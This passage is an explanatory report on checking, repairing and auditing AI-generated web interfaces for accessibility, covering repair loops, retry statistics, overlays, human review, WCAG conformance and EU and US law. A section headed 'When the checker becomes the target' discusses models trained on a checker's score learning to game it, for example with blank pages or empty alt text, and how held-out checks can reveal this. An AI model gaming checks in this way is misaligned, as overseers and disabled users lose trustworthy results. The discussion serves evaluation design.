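The loop checks every repaired draft again before anyone sees it. The fallback doesn't need to be checked at runtime because a developer tested it before launch.

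To check a page before the user sees it, the app should draw it outside the visible area rather than hide it with `display: none`. Browsers give no size or position to content hidden that way, and axe-core skips it. The app should also use the user's window width, zoom, text size and color theme, since a form that fits a laptop may not fit a phone.

The gate tests a hidden copy of the page by opening menus and date pickers, submitting forms with fields missing, and pressing Tab through the whole page. *WebUIProof* (2026), a benchmark for models that write web interfaces, uses an agent with a limited number of steps for this testing. The gate must disconnect the hidden copy from the live booking service. Testing leaves typed text and open dialogs behind, so the user gets a fresh copy.

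The times below are illustrative, for a small screen such as the booking form.

| Step | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Generate the screen | 10 |
| Validate the code or data | 0.1 |
| Render out of sight | 0.5 |
| Check the opening state | 0.4 |
| Open and check five more states | 4 |
| Total if the first draft passes | 15 |

Each repair that rewrites the whole screen adds 15 seconds, so three attempts take 45. If each draft has a 60% chance of passing, with a limit of three attempts, the average is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts, or a wait of about 23 seconds. Google's whole pages often take a minute or two to write, so three attempts could take up to six minutes. InterA11y needed almost two minutes to judge one element against one criterion, and a judge that slow would be too slow to use before display.

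Smaller repairs save the most time. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen et al., 2026) recommends giving the model one violation at a time, with only the relevant styles, and asking for the smallest edit that fixes it. *A11YRepair* (2026) instead groups violations that share a component, a region of code or a WCAG criterion, and repairs each group together. Grouping seems better for contrast violations, because many of them often share one color.

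### Streaming and later updates

An app that streams a screen can check and release one card at a time, but it can't finish checking rules about the whole screen until the last card arrives. Suppose the design system allows one primary button per screen, and the first and fourth cards each have one. The user may already be reading the first card when the fourth arrives, so the app has to repair the fourth, even if its button matters more.

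The app could also show the draft immediately and check it afterwards. The interface may then break the rules for the first few seconds, and a user halfway through a form may lose their place and what they have typed when the app swaps in the corrected version.

Later updates can break the rules because passing the checks covers only one version of a screen with one set of data. If the next restaurant has a 60-character name, the name may run over the price. If the name field comes back empty, a button that takes its label from that field loses its accessible name. The checks have to run again on a hidden copy of each new version while the old version stays on screen.

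Repeating the check before display each time the data changes isn't practical for a price that changes every second. For such data, the check can test extreme values in advance, such as the longest name and an empty field, and the app can reject values outside the range that passed. A user who turns the phone sideways or doubles the text size also gets a layout that the check may never have covered.

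### What repair loops achieve

Small tests of repair look encouraging. Wanscher and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT repaired 37 of 39 violations on two websites. They also cite a larger test on 88 sites, where only about 70% of violations were fixable and contrast was among the systematic failures. *AccessGuru* (2025) presents a system that uses models to find and correct violations. Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues report in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) that it cut violation scores by up to 84%. They add that developers of multi-agent systems, in which separate agents plan, repair and validate, have mostly tested them on individual cases in controlled applications.

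#### FeedA11y

Suh and Malek proposed FeedA11y, a repair loop in which the model writes a page, receives a report of its violations and revises it. In *A11YN*, Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the loop for three steps on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small and now old model, using 300 requests based on real web pages. They measured an "inaccessibility rate", which is the sum of the faulty elements' severity scores, from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical), divided by the number of elements.

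The loop lowered the rate from 0.38 to 0.21 and used about 4,600 extra tokens per request. The number of elements with serious faults fell only from 978 to 841 over the 300 pages, and the number with minor faults rose from 1 to 11. Part of the drop in the rate came from the pages having more elements. The published figures imply that the total grew from about 14,200 to 17,000, so weighted faults fell by 34% while the rate fell by 45%. About 4.5 faulty elements per page remained, down from 7.2, so a gate that required zero would still have rejected many of these pages.

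#### WebAccessVL

The best published result comes from *WebAccessVL* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to repair web pages. The researchers corrected 1,500 pages by hand, spending seven to ten minutes on each, and used 500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The model receives a page's HTML, a screenshot and a report from IBM's checker that lists the rule, problem and location for each violation. After each repair, the checker runs again and sends the model a new report. Most pages stopped improving after the second pass.

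Violations fell from an average of 5.34 per page to 0.211. Since a page can't have a fraction of a violation, at most 21% of the pages still had any, and a gate using the same checker would have let at least 79% through. GPT-5, when prompted with detailed instructions on WCAG, left an average of 1.68 violations per page.

The trained model also preserved the page's appearance far better than GPT-5. Its output closely matched a screenshot of the hand-corrected page in 90% of cases, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5. Redesigning a page during repair matters less at runtime, when no user has seen the original, but it can undo the design system's choices.

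The same IBM checker guided the repairs and scored them, so the 0.211 figure excludes any problems the checker misses. The pages came from WebSight, a synthetic dataset, so they are closer to generated interfaces than a sample of real websites would be. The metrics cover code, appearance and alt text, but not whether a form still works after repair.

#### When the loop adds nothing

Oyelayo and colleagues compared a single repair attempt with a loop of up to three attempts on 308 files with known violations. They used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with no special training for the task. A repair passed if axe-core found fewer violations than before, the HTML was valid, and the page's structure stayed similar.

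| Measure | One repair | Up to three repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations per file (3.98 before) | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Files with no violations left | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Files with their structure preserved | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Cost per file | $0.016 | $0.024 |

The check-and-repair loop increased the cost by about half and produced no measurable improvement. A gate that accepted only screens with no detected violations would have shown the fallback for about three-quarters of the files.

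Several differences could explain why Zheng and colleagues did so much better. Their model had learned from examples of good repairs, and its reports gave the location of each fault. Oyelayo and colleagues suspect their feedback was too general. They also removed script and style elements from each page before giving it to the model, which hides many of the colors needed to repair contrast. A runtime gate has the complete code, so it can avoid this problem.

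Some repairs added faults. Kimi gave several elements the same identifier, so an attribute meant to refer to one could refer to another. It also hid a dialog from screen readers while leaving its controls reachable by keyboard, and created radio buttons without a group. On one news page, repairs increased the number of violations from 17 to 24.

The repairs were slow as well as imperfect. Each call produced about 20,000 tokens on average, which would take more than three minutes to generate at 100 tokens a second. The paper's average latency of under half a second per call can't include that generation time.

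#### Accepting only improvements

Wanscher and colleagues measured how AI edits affect a page's accessibility when nothing checks them afterward. Their browser extension uses a small model, running on the user's own computer, to generate extra styles meant to make the page more accessible. In 100 trials with five models, 24 edits improved the page and 20 made it worse. On ten sites already known for good accessibility, 14 edits improved the page and 14 made it worse. The models often improved font size and line height, which one broad style can change. They broke contrast about as often as they fixed it, because they were given the style rules but not which colors ended up behind which text.

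The team then built a loop that checks the page, applies an edit and checks again. It keeps the edit only if the total number of violations falls and no new type of violation appears. Otherwise, it restores the page and tries again, up to three times. On 42 test pages, the loop rejected all 126 edits from a program written to cause harm. When a program supplied correct fixes, the loop repaired all 30 faulty pages. These results show that the rule for accepting edits works, but the tests used no language model, so they don't show how often a model would produce an edit worth accepting.

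The rule can also accept an edit that makes part of the page worse. Suppose a page has one button without a name and three pale captions. An edit that fixes the captions but removes a second button's name lowers the total from four faults to two and adds no new type of fault, so the loop accepts it, even though screen reader users can no longer tell what the second button does. A stricter rule would compare faults element by element. Even that isn't enough to enforce a hard constraint, because a page can improve and still violate it.

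Coded accessibility checks won't detect when a repair removes a feature, as happened on sites that coding agents built with an accessibility skill. Huq and colleagues recommend that repairs include tests for such regressions. At runtime, a gate could require a repaired booking form to complete a test booking.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each try passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is:

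```
1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.6 and n = 3:   1 − 0.4³ = 0.936
```

A pass rate of 60%, which is what Microsoft measured with a page or two of instructions, would then become 93.6% with three tries. But 60% is an average over many requests, and retries help only if each request has a reasonable chance of its own. The same average can hide very different situations:

| How the 60% arises | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
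| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request passes 60% of the time | 60% | 93.6% | 99.99% |
| Half pass 95% of the time, half 25% | 60% | 78.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% always pass, 40% never do | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The results of Oyelayo and colleagues' loop looked much like the last row. 67% of files passed on the first try, another 2% passed on the second, and 31% failed all three. If each try had independently had a 67% chance of passing, 96% of files would have passed within three tries. Only about 6% of the files that failed the first try passed the second, even though a file could pass by having fewer violations rather than none.

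On some tasks, models fail almost every time. In *A11y-Bench*, Tschoner (2025) gave three open-weight models 51 real accessibility bugs from open-source projects, and the models together fully resolved one. All 90 websites that Huq and colleagues' coding agents built without a skill had low contrast, and generating those sites again would probably have produced the same problem.

A company can find out which situation it is in by running each common type of request ten times and recording the results by type as well as overall. If a login form passes six times in ten, retries are worth the wait. If a form with validation never passes, each retry only delays the fallback, and a developer should build that form by hand or add it to the component catalog.

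### When the checker becomes the target

Even independent retries only raise the chance that a draft passes the checker. Suppose 60% of drafts are sound, 20% have a fault that the checker finds and 20% have a fault that it misses. With three tries, 99.2% of requests get a screen that passes. But only 60 of every 80 passing drafts are sound, so a quarter of the displayed screens are faulty however many retries are allowed.

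A page can pass every check and still be unusable. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* (2019), the web developer Manuel Matuzović built a page that shut out as many people as he could, including keyboard and screen reader users. Lighthouse still gave it 100 out of 100 for accessibility, because a checker that reads names, roles and colors doesn't test whether people can use the page. For example, a script that cancels every key press leaves correctly labeled buttons that no keyboard can operate. A check before display that pressed Tab would catch this, but not buttons whose clear, well-formed labels belong to other buttons.

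#### Training on the checker's score

Yoon and colleagues made axe-core's results the goal of training. Their method, A11yn, has Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write six pages for each of 6,800 requests and scores each page by the number of faulty elements:

```
penalty = 0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical
reward  = 2 − penalty, but never below 0
```

Pale captions count as a serious fault, so a page with five of them scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a page with seven or more scores zero. Training then makes the model more likely to generate pages that score above their group's average.

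On the 300 test requests, training cut the inaccessibility rate from 0.38 to 0.15, lower than FeedA11y's 0.21 and without any extra calls to the model. Elements with serious faults fell from 978 to 481, and those with critical faults from 40 to 24. About 2.5 faulty elements per page remained, so pages still need checking before display, though there are fewer faults to find.

About half of the drop came from a single rule, which requires all content to sit inside landmarks. Its violations fell from 894 to 143. Oyelayo and colleagues list that rule as a Deque recommendation, not a WCAG criterion. Wrapping everything in one `<main>` tag can satisfy it, clearing dozens of violations at once without helping anyone navigate the page. The number of low-contrast elements fell less, from 702 to 418.

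Axe-core provided both the training reward and the test results, so the test measured what the training had rewarded. GPT-4.1 rated the pages' appearance and content at 3.6 out of 5 before and after training, but no disabled person tried them. Even the paper's example of an accessible result contains a link that reads "Click this link!" and an arrow that links to the next page but has only "Right arrow icon" as its alt text.

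#### Demonstrated and predicted gaming

The reward formula has no term for content, so a blank page could score a perfect 2. In principle, a model could also learn tricks such as writing `alt=""` on every image. Nothing in A11yn's results shows that either happened. The trained model's pages had about a tenth fewer elements than before, and their appearance scores held steady. The training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior, which may have helped.

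Matuzović's page therefore shows that someone can fool a checker on purpose, but not that models learn to do so. The nearest evidence from generative UI concerns faulty rewards. *When Interfaces Speak* audited its training reward and found that a good score for overall quality could outweigh the use of icons the library didn't have. It then added a fixed check that quality can't override and a multiplier for accessibility.

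*ReLook* (2025) describes a similar precaution when training a model to write web pages, with a second model scoring screenshots of them. The reward is zero if any required screenshot fails, because malformed code might otherwise score well for looking plausible. The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80% during training.

Both teams expected a single quality score to reward some broken pages, and the first team found one. Calò and colleagues suggest using model judges' scores as rewards for accessibility too, which would extend training to labels and alt text. The model being trained could then learn to produce whatever wording the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong.

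A company can look for signs that a model is gaming the checks by keeping some of them out of both training and repair. If the score on the visible checks rises while the score on the hidden ones stays flat, the model is probably learning to pass the visible checks rather than to follow the rules.

### Accessibility overlays

Repair in the browser is already sold commercially in the form of accessibility overlays, which are scripts that a site's owner adds to a finished page. An overlay tries to correct faults when the page loads, for example by adding names and alt text, and usually offers visitors a menu of settings for contrast or text size.

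The best-known case over claims made for overlays involves accessiBe, which said that its overlay, accessWidget, could make any website conform to WCAG. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint and a proposed settlement. The FTC alleged that the claim was false and that accessWidget had failed to fix basic parts of some customers' sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The FTC made the order final in April.

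The order required accessiBe to pay $1 million. It also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website conform or keep it conforming as the content changes. Sellers of runtime gates would be especially tempted to make the second claim, since a gate exists to handle changing content.

Specialists and disabled users are mostly critical of overlays. In WebAIM's 2021 survey of accessibility practitioners, 67% rated overlays and similar tools as not very or not at all effective. Among respondents with disabilities, 72% did, and only 2.4% rated them very effective. The *Overlay Fact Sheet*, signed by hundreds of practitioners and users, argues that overlays can interfere with people's own assistive technology and duplicate settings they already have. Both sources reflect the opinions of people who chose to respond and don't measure how well people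 complete tasks. The products have also changed since 2021.

Repair is harder for an overlay than for a gate. An overlay works on a finished page from someone else and has to guess what an unlabeled icon does, while a gate can use the user's request and the model's code. An overlay also has no fallback, so visitors get the page even if the repair fails. But both can pass a checker by adding a useless label such as "button".

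Earlier tools for repairing pages in the browser were more reliable because they did less. Wanscher and colleagues describe Accessmonkey, which let people share scripts that fixed particular pages, and Social Accessibility, where volunteers supplied missing descriptions. A person wrote and checked each fix, so every new page needed new work. A company could similarly have a developer write a tested fix for each fault that recurs in its gate's logs.

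### When a person has to approve the screen

A gate can also pass doubtful screens to a person instead of showing the fallback. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes such a system for the medication instructions that patients receive after seeing a doctor. ("IUI" stands for intelligent user interface.) A model adapts the text and layout to the patient, who may have a cognitive disability or low vision. Programs then score how easy the text is to read, how closely it keeps the source's meaning, and whether its facts agree with the source.

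A screen must go to a reviewer before the patient sees it if, for example:

- the text is too hard to read for the patient's profile
- the dose, timing or way of taking the drug contradicts the medication record
- a warning about a known risk is missing

Reviewers with clinical or accessibility expertise can approve the screen, edit it or send it back, and the system logs their reasons. Other staff watch the totals across screens and adjust the thresholds, rules or prompts if reviewers keep overriding the same kind of result or more and more screens need review.

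A coded check is well suited to comparing a dose with a medication record, since both are structured data. The policy also requires review of any output with "safety-critical segments", which seems too broad because almost every medication sheet contains a dose. Read literally, the policy would send nearly all of them to a person, although Jerry and colleagues want to avoid reviewing every screen.

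The system has been built, but the paper reports no user study and lists testing the automatic scores against human judgment as future work. So there are no figures yet for how many screens go to review, how long patients wait or how many errors reviewers catch. The paper cites research showing that people who supervise automated systems can come to rely on them too much, so a reviewer who has approved 50 good sheets in a row may read the next one less carefully.

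The policy also sends people only flagged screens, but the faults that a gate misses are in the screens it approves. A company can estimate how common these faults are by having people, including disabled users, try a random sample of approved screens. If they try 300 and find no serious fault, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved screens have a serious fault that such testing would reveal. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

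## Can an interface that differs for every user be audited as conforming?

A government buyer or a regulator usually wants to know whether a product conforms to WCAG, not how often its screens fail in a sample. No audit can currently establish conformance for every screen of a product that generates screens at runtime, because WCAG defines conformance for pages and auditors can't test a page before it exists. A company can still make narrower claims about screens it has tested or components that stay the same.

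### WCAG's conditions for conformance

A public claim of conformance is optional, but a company that makes one must give the date, the WCAG version and level, the pages covered and the technologies those pages rely on. Each of those pages must meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty with generated screens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformance level | The page meets every criterion at the claimed level and any lower level | Today's booking form may pass and tomorrow's fail |
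| Full pages | No part of the page is left out, and its layout for each screen size conforms | Each user's page combines different parts |
| Complete processes | Every page needed to finish a task conforms | The number and order of steps can change with the request |
| Accessibility-supported technology | The page relies only on features that work with users' browsers and assistive technology | The model may use a feature that nobody has tried with a screen reader |
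| Non-interference | No content traps the keyboard, flashes dangerously, or plays sound or moves without a way to stop it | Any new screen could contain such content |

The full-page condition is especially strict for chat products, because WCAG treats everything that loads from one web address as one page. If a conversation contains nine accessible answers and one inaccessible chart, the page doesn't conform. Putting the chart in a frame doesn't help, and the UK Department for Education gives the example of a whole page that fails to conform because a frame on it contains an inaccessible report.

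Under the condition on complete processes, small failure rates add up. If each screen has a 99% chance of conforming, independently of the others, and a booking takes four screens, about 96% of bookings will conform from start to finish. Putting all the steps on one page doesn't avoid this. When W3C's working group discussed the condition in 2020, Kirkpatrick, then Adobe's head of accessibility, pointed out that a step can also be one section of a single form.

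A few criteria also require comparing pages. Under criterion 3.2.4 (level AA), controls that do the same thing must have consistent names across a set of pages. Criterion 3.2.6 (level A) requires help links to stay in the same relative order. Neither can be verified by checking a single screen before display. The model might label buttons that do the same thing "Confirm" on one screen and "Complete reservation" on the next, and both screens would pass.

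#### Alternate versions

A page that fails can still conform if it has a conforming alternate version. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1* requires the alternate version to provide the same information and functions in the same language and be equally up to date. Users also need an accessible way to reach it. A booking form that a developer built and tested could qualify if the app's permanent menu links to it. A paragraph about fractals could not qualify as an alternate version of Google's fractal explorer because it would not provide the same functions.

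A fallback that replaces a rejected draft is different. Users see only the fallback, so it has to conform like any other page.

WCAG also allows a statement of partial conformance for outside content that the page's author doesn't control, such as user comments. This is a poor fit for generated screens, because the company chose the model, wrote the prompt and can block the output. Another option for outside content is to monitor it and repair faults within two business days, but that could be too late for a generated booking form, which may exist for only two minutes.

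### How auditors sample a product

Auditors rarely test every page of a large site, so W3C publishes a method for choosing a sample. The current version, *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (July 2026), covers apps and other digital products as well as websites, and therefore refers to "views" instead of pages. One of its editors, who works for the Dutch government, writes on hidde.blog that it is the most common reporting method in the Netherlands, where the government collects conformance reports on a dashboard.

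The auditor defines the product, the target level, and the browsers and assistive technology it must work with. After exploring the product, the auditor picks a structured sample that covers its common views, essential functions, types of content and technologies. The auditor then adds randomly chosen views equal to 10% of that sample, so 8 for a sample of 80. If a sampled view belongs to a process, the sample must include the whole process.

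The auditor uses the random views to test whether the structured sample was representative. If they contain a new type of content or a new kind of fault, the auditor adds more structured views and compares again, until nothing new turns up.

Eight random views are too few to find uncommon screen types reliably. If 10% of a product's screens are of a type missing from the structured sample, the chance that all eight random views also miss it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. On an ordinary website, the auditor can ask the developers which templates they built, but developers have no such list when a model writes whole pages.

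Auditors can draw random views from server logs, which WCAG-EM accepts as a source. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of sampled screens whose type appears only once to estimate the chance that the next screen will be of a type the sample lacks. If 24 of 300 logged screens are the only ones of their type, that chance is about 8%. If a product keeps producing new types, the auditor's comparison may never reach a stable result.

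Even a thorough sample can't support a claim that a whole website conforms to WCAG, because pages outside the sample may always contain unidentified errors. To make that claim, a company must have evaluated every page or created every page in a process "that ensures that they each satisfy all the conformance requirements." Only the second option is realistic for a generated interface.

"Ensures" is a strict requirement, though. A component catalog can ensure that its buttons work from a keyboard, but no current process can ensure that a model's alt text describes a chart correctly.

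### Auditing the generator

An auditor can examine the system that produces the screens as well as the screens. The idea predates generative UI. W3C's 2020 working draft *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* says that when websites build pages on demand, testing every variation may not be feasible, and some faults appear only with unusual combinations of content.

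The draft suggests borrowing from software testing by testing each step of the publishing process on its own, with valid and invalid content, and then testing steps in pairs. Developers could also build pages from a few fully tested templates, limit images to a library with approved alt text, or have authors write in a format more abstract than HTML. A2UI is similar to the last suggestion. None of these measures guarantees that every page is free of faults, and the draft doesn't present them as a substitute for conformance.

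Ordinary publishing software usually gives the same output for the same input, but a model may not. One passing test therefore gives less evidence about the model than about a button component. In a catalog-based booking app, the auditor could divide the work like this:

- operate each component by keyboard and screen reader in every state
- feed the check before display screens with known faults, including ones its developers haven't seen, and count how many it blocks
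- test the fallback as an ordinary page
- sample the labels, alt text and arrangements that the model produces

The draft also discusses the phrase "substantially conforms", which people use for sites that are broadly accessible but have some faults. W3C had not defined the phrase or set a threshold for it, so a company that used it for a generated product would have to explain what it meant.

#### Do the authoring tool guidelines fit?

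W3C's Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG) 2.0, published in 2015, is a standard for software that produces web content. One part covers whether disabled authors can use the tool. The other covers whether the tool helps authors produce accessible content, and it has two criteria for content the tool generates automatically.

Criterion B.1.1.1 applies after an authoring session, when the author can no longer make changes. Either the tool must not generate content at that stage, or authors must be able to specify that the content be accessible. Criterion B.1.1.2 applies during a session and requires at least one of four things:

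- The content is accessible without any input from the author.
- The tool asks the author for the necessary accessibility information.
- The tool checks the content automatically afterward.
- The tool suggests that the author check it.

How these requirements apply to generative UI depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who wrote the prompt and the catalog, the authoring session ended before launch and B.1.1.1 applies. On a literal reading, the developer could satisfy it with a setting that tells the model to make everything accessible. But in Microsoft's test, only 37% of samples passed with that instruction. A stricter reading would require the setting to work, which would again have to be proved.

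If the user who asks for the booking form counts as its author, B.1.1.2 applies. The tool could then comply by checking the form and displaying it even if it fails the check, or by suggesting that a blind customer check the form before booking a table. These options make sense for an employee who can correct a web page before publishing it, but they make little sense for someone who has to use the page immediately.

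ATAG also defines an authoring tool as software for making content that other people will use. A generator may fall outside that definition when someone uses it to make a screen only for themselves. Other parts of ATAG fit better, including its requirements for accessible templates and for help with checking and repair. A company could adopt these for its generator, but meeting ATAG wouldn't establish that any particular screen meets WCAG.

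#### WCAG 3.0

W3C (2026) plans to incorporate some material from ATAG into WCAG 3.0, according to a September draft. The draft would also let a company limit a conformance claim to a process, a path or certain components. A catalog's developer might then claim conformance for a date picker without claiming it for every screen that contains one. W3C is still working out which requirements would apply to these limited claims.

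The draft also introduces "assertions", which are documented statements about how an organization works. A company might assert that it tested captions with people who need them and fixed the problems they found. Similar assertions could describe how a company tests a generator. But in the current draft, assertions don't count toward conformance, which still requires meeting every core requirement within the claimed scope. W3C expects to work on the standard for several more years.

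### What 300 clean screens prove

Random sampling can't establish conformance, but it can limit how common failures are likely to be. As with the sample of approved screens, 300 random screens without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, p:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But the calculation assumes that the test finds every failing screen. If the test finds only a share s of them, the auditor sees failures at the rate s × p, and the bound becomes:

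```
p = (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) / s

s = 1      p ≈ 1%
s = 0.5    p ≈ 2%
s = 0.2    p ≈ 5%
s = 0      no bound
```

For a fault the test can't detect, s is zero. If every screen had wrong alt text, a checker that only tests whether alt text exists would still give 300 clean results. A company also can't use published coverage figures as s, because they usually measure the share of issues or criteria, not the share of failing screens, that a test catches.

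The auditor needs tests beyond the checks that the company ran before display, because every displayed screen has already passed those checks. These tests should preferably include use by disabled people.

#### A million screens a day

For a product that displays a million screens a day, even a small failure rate affects many people.

| Clean random sample | Upper bound | Possible failures per day | If the test finds half of failing screens |
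| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 | Up to 200 |

The same people may also encounter these failures repeatedly. If all the failing screens are tax forms, someone who needs a tax form may never get a usable one.

An overall bound on the failure rate can hide a complete failure for a small group. To show that each of ten types of request fails less than 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 300 clean screens of each type, or 3,000 in total. The sample also has to include the window sizes, text sizes and color themes people use, because tests with default settings give no bound for someone who doubles the text size.

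Larger samples take a long time when people do the testing. At one hour per screen, 3,000 screens would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

#### When the sample expires

The bound applies only to the system and the mix of requests that the auditor sampled. A new model may be much worse at following the same prompt, as some were in Microsoft's test. A new prompt can also change behavior that its author didn't mean to change.

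The failure rate can rise even if nobody touches the system. Suppose forms with validation fail 30% of the time and all other screens fail 0.2% of the time. The overall rate then depends on how many users ask for forms:

```
Forms are 2% of screens:    0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.8%
Forms are 20% of screens:   0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 0.2% ≈ 6.2%
```

If the company adds a tax service in spring, a clean sample from January is no longer good evidence. If the company has recorded results by type, it could recalculate the rate for the new mix. After a model update, it needs new samples of every type.

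WCAG-EM suggests that an auditor who tests a product again replace about half of the sample and keep the rest for comparison. With a generator, the auditor could keep half of the requests but would have to generate all the screens again. WCAG-EM also warns that even minor changes can quickly make evaluations done during development obsolete, and says not to use those evaluations for statements about the finished product. Evaluations of a generator whose model or prompt changes every week can become obsolete in much the same way.

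### What a conformance report could truthfully state

Large buyers often ask vendors for an accessibility conformance report. Vendors usually write it using the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form published by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. The vendor rates the product on each criterion and explains the rating, but doesn't have to claim that the product conforms.

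"Supports" means the product has at least one way of meeting the criterion without known defects. "Partially Supports" means some of its functions don't meet the criterion, and "Does Not Support" means most don't. The word "known" can be abused, since a company that never tests its model's alt text won't know of any defects in it.

For a hypothetical booking app with a strict component catalog, honest entries might look like this:

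| Criterion | Rating | Remarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | Supports | The model can use only catalog version 3.2. Testers operated every component by keyboard in every state. |
| 1.4.3 Contrast | Supports | Every permitted pair of text and background colors passes. The catalog doesn't allow text over images. |
| 1.1.1 Text alternatives | Partially Supports | The model writes the alt text. Reviewers rejected 9 of 300 random descriptions from November 2026. |
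| 1.3.2 Meaningful sequence | Partially Supports | The model chooses the order of components. Reviewers found 4 confusing orders in 300 random screens. |

Nine bad descriptions in 300 is a rate of 3%, with an upper bound of about 5%. A buyer can learn more from that figure than from "Partially Supports" alone, which could describe almost any failure rate. If the model wrote whole pages instead, the app would probably get only "Partially Supports" for keyboard use too, unless its checks could prove that every control worked by keyboard.

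The report could also include a statement such as:

> These results apply to the model, prompt and catalog versions listed below, and to requests made in November 2026. We haven't established that every generated screen conforms to WCAG.

WCAG-EM has a format for public evaluation statements, but this app couldn't use it to report that its sample passed. Every sampled view must meet the target level, with limited exceptions for third-party content and unsupported languages. The product's owner must also commit to keeping the statement accurate. W3C also warns that a single overall score can be misleading, so "99% accessible" would be a poor summary of the table. The accessiBe order shows the legal risk of claiming, without evidence, that an automated product keeps content conformant as it changes.

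#### The records an auditor needs

On an ordinary website, an auditor can often return to a page to confirm a fault. With a generated screen, the same request may produce something else, so the company has to keep the original. WCAG-EM recommends archiving the tested views along with the tools, settings and methods used, though it makes this optional. For generative UI, the record should contain at least:

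| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The user's request and any data sent to the model | To reproduce the task, including a missing name or an unusually long one |
| The full prompt, or its exact version | To see which rules the model received |
| The model's exact version and settings | To tell whether an update changed the results |
| The catalog and renderer versions | To identify the code that drew the controls |
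| Every draft and repair | To find faults that a repair introduced |
| The page structure as displayed, with a screenshot | To test what the user actually received |
| Window size, zoom, language and theme | To reproduce faults that depend on them |
| Check results, with tool versions and the final decision | To see whether a check missed the fault or the system ignored the result |

The record should include the structure as displayed, because scripts and later updates can change the page after the model has written it. It should also show when the user received the fallback. Otherwise, a product could have a very low failure rate because it almost never displays what the model generates.

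Jerry, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface*, describe a system that automatically creates parts of such a record. For each adaptation, it links the user's need to a rule, the accessibility requirement behind that rule and the resulting component, so a reviewer can trace why, for example, a medication screen uses pictograms. They say that most generative systems lack such links, and cite earlier work finding that these systems rarely capture verifiable evidence of compliance. A trace shows which rule the system applied but not whether the pictogram was clear, and the team hasn't yet run a full user evaluation.

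Detailed records create a privacy problem because a request may mention an illness and a person's settings may reveal a disability. Jerry and colleagues' system stores only references that don't identify users, such as the identifiers of requirements and components. That protects patients, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct a faulty screen from the identifiers alone. A company could keep full records for a random sample of users who agree, and generate other test screens from invented data. The sample might not represent every user, though, because people who agree may differ from those who don't.

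### What the law requires now

#### European Union

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers certain products and consumer services, including online shops, banking, e-books and parts of passenger transport. General chatbots aren't listed, but an app that lets consumers buy things or book restaurants may count as an e-commerce service. Wilson (2026) notes in *EAA* that coverage depends on where the customers are, not where the company is headquartered. Very small service providers are exempt.

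The Act states its requirements in general terms, and a European standard, EN 301 549, supplies the technical detail. Luken (2026), in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!*, reports that a new version came out on September 2, 2026, and adopts WCAG 2.2 at level AA. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, products that meet the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Luken expected the citation around November 30. The Act is a directive, so each member state enforces it through national law.

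Conforming to WCAG alone isn't enough to meet EN 301 549, which also has requirements in other areas, including real-time communication and users' preferences. It covers authoring tools too, so a company that sells a generator to other businesses may have duties beyond making its own screens accessible.

The Act also requires service providers to have procedures that keep their services in conformity and to account for changes in how they provide them. Replacing the model behind an interface would presumably be such a change, so a single audit before launch would not be enough, even if every screen it covered passed.

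*The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis, 2026) reports fewer headline penalties than forecast and a few court cases with opposite outcomes. In one of the stricter cases, according to *El 71% de accesibilidad no te salva* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a court in Caen, France, gave the supermarket chain Carrefour six months to make its shopping site and app accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay. Carrefour argued that it already met 71% of the French accessibility standard, but the court treated accessibility as an obligation to achieve a result, not just to make an effort.

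If other courts follow that approach, a well-run generator audit won't excuse an inaccessible checkout, though it could still help a company find and correct the fault. But the Carrefour figure concerns partial compliance with a standard, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a product that fails on 1% of its screens.

#### United States

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments. A 2024 rule requires their websites and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. In April 2026, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) delayed both deadlines by about a year:

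| Government | Current deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Population of 50,000 or more | April 26, 2027 |
| Population under 50,000, or a special district | April 26, 2028 |

The delay affects only the technical standard. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) notes that governments still have their general duties not to discriminate and to communicate effectively, and that people can still sue.

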